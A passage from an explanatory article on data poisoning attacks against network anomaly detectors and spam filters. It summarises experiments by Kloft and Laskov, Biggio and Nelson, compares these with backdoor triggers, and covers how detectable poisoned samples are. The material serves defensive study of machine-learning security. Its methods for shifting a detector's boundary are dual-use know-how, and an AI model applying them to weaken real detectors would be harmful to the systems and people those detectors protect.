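The balance above assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. As the mean moves, some normal points may fall outside the radius, and the detector stops learning from them. They then no longer pull the mean back, so the attack can accelerate. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose stopping the updates and restoring a safe version when the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α. With this rule, the average displacement is at most

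$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}\,r$$

They suggest α = 0.5% for their data, five times the original false-positive rate. At a 15.2% share, this raises the maximum only from 0.179r to 0.185r. The protection requires a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate, so they suggest holding back new traffic, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

### More flexible models of normal traffic

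The amount of poisoned data needed to weaken a detector can change greatly when the detector learns a more complicated boundary than a sphere. Biggio and colleagues studied a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. The detector classified web packets by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred. The training data contained 20,000 normal packets, and the test data contained another 20,000 plus 205 malicious ones.

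The simulated attacker adds packets with the same byte frequencies as the intrusions she plans to send later. She could make them harmless by shuffling an intrusion's bytes, which leaves the frequencies unchanged. The researchers copied the feature values of the test intrusions directly into the training data instead of building such packets.

The experiment compared two values of γ, which controls how closely the detector's boundary follows individual training points. Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Its performance dropped sharply as poisoned data was added, and it was the worse choice by a poisoning rate of about 1%. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the rate passed 30%, and then declined only slightly.

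A rate of 1% means about 200 poisoned packets, roughly one for each test intrusion. With γ = 0.5, the model forms a small region of normality around each training point, so one copy of an intrusion can be enough to make the model accept it as normal. With γ = 0.01, the boundary is smoother and the 20,000 normal packets have more influence over the whole space. This attack unusually favours the attacker because her copies match the later intrusions exactly. An intrusion that differed from the training copy might fall outside such a small region.

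These results are areas under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, so they don't give the share of intrusions missed.

Another early experiment measured the amount of poisoned data by traffic volume. Nelson attacked a detector that monitored the Abilene network, which connected 12 sites across the United States. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in traffic volumes, then looks for anomalies in the variation those patterns don't explain. Before launching a denial-of-service attack, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, along the route she plans to use. The detector then learns to treat large variations on that route as normal.

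Nelson compared attackers with different amounts of information about the network's traffic. With 10% chaff (added traffic), PCA's trade-off between detection and false alarms became significantly worse. A robust variant performed about as well as PCA without poisoning, and poisoning changed its performance only slightly. The 10% refers to the volume of added traffic, so it isn't comparable with a 10% poisoning rate.

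He also tested attacks that increased the chaff each week by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15%. The two faster schedules significantly raised the false-negative rate within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice. Over ten weeks, growth of 15% a week multiplies the chaff by about four, while growth of 1% increases it by a tenth. A full measure of the attack's strength therefore includes both the final volume of chaff and how quickly the attacker reached it.

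### Is a backdoor cheaper?

The published figures partly support the idea that a trigger reduces the amount of poison needed. Spelter and colleagues' password-guessing backdoor worked every time with 0.005% poison, while the attacker in Kloft and Laskov's experiment needed at least 5.5% of new traffic. A rare trigger needs less poison because few correct samples contain it.

But the ranges of poisoning rates that work with and without a trigger overlap. The support vector machine with γ = 0.5 had already deteriorated at 1% poisoning, whereas one clean-label backdoor in Severi and colleagues' tests succeeded only 63% of the time at 10% poisoning. The choice of detector and the attacker's control over labels can matter as much as the presence of a trigger.

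A spam filter is another exception. Nelson trained one on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and then added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the new total. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that it was unusable. Each attack email contained many ordinary words, which the filter then treated as signs of spam. A small number of samples can do great damage without a trigger if each affects many features at once.

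Users would soon notice that spam attack because their legitimate mail would disappear. A large shift in an anomaly detector's mean would be equally obvious. If the mean moves by 3r, the old and new spheres don't overlap, and the detector flags all the normal traffic it originally accepted. The 3,000-point attack in the earlier table would therefore be easy to detect in a test on clean data. After a shift of 0.18r, the two spheres still mostly overlap, so the attack could let a nearby exploit through while changing the false-positive rate very little.

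Poisoned samples may also be easy to spot. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) found that a very simple outlier detector could often catch poisoning designed to damage feature selection the most. The paper adds a penalty to the attacker's objective to make the poisoning harder to detect.

The mean-shifting attack has a similar trade-off. The most effective points all lie at the edge of the sphere, where normal points are rare. An attacker could hide them better by placing them halfway to the edge, but each would then push the mean only half as far. To move the mean by 0.179r, she would need about 26% of the traffic instead of 15.2%.

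Overall recall on clean test data may also change little even when a detector becomes much worse at catching a rare type of attack. In the port-scan example, missing every scan would lower overall recall by only two percentage points. The test labels must come from a source the attacker hasn't poisoned. If the attacker has relabelled 60% of the port scans as benign in both the training and test data, a detector that calls every scan benign will appear to classify most of them correctly.
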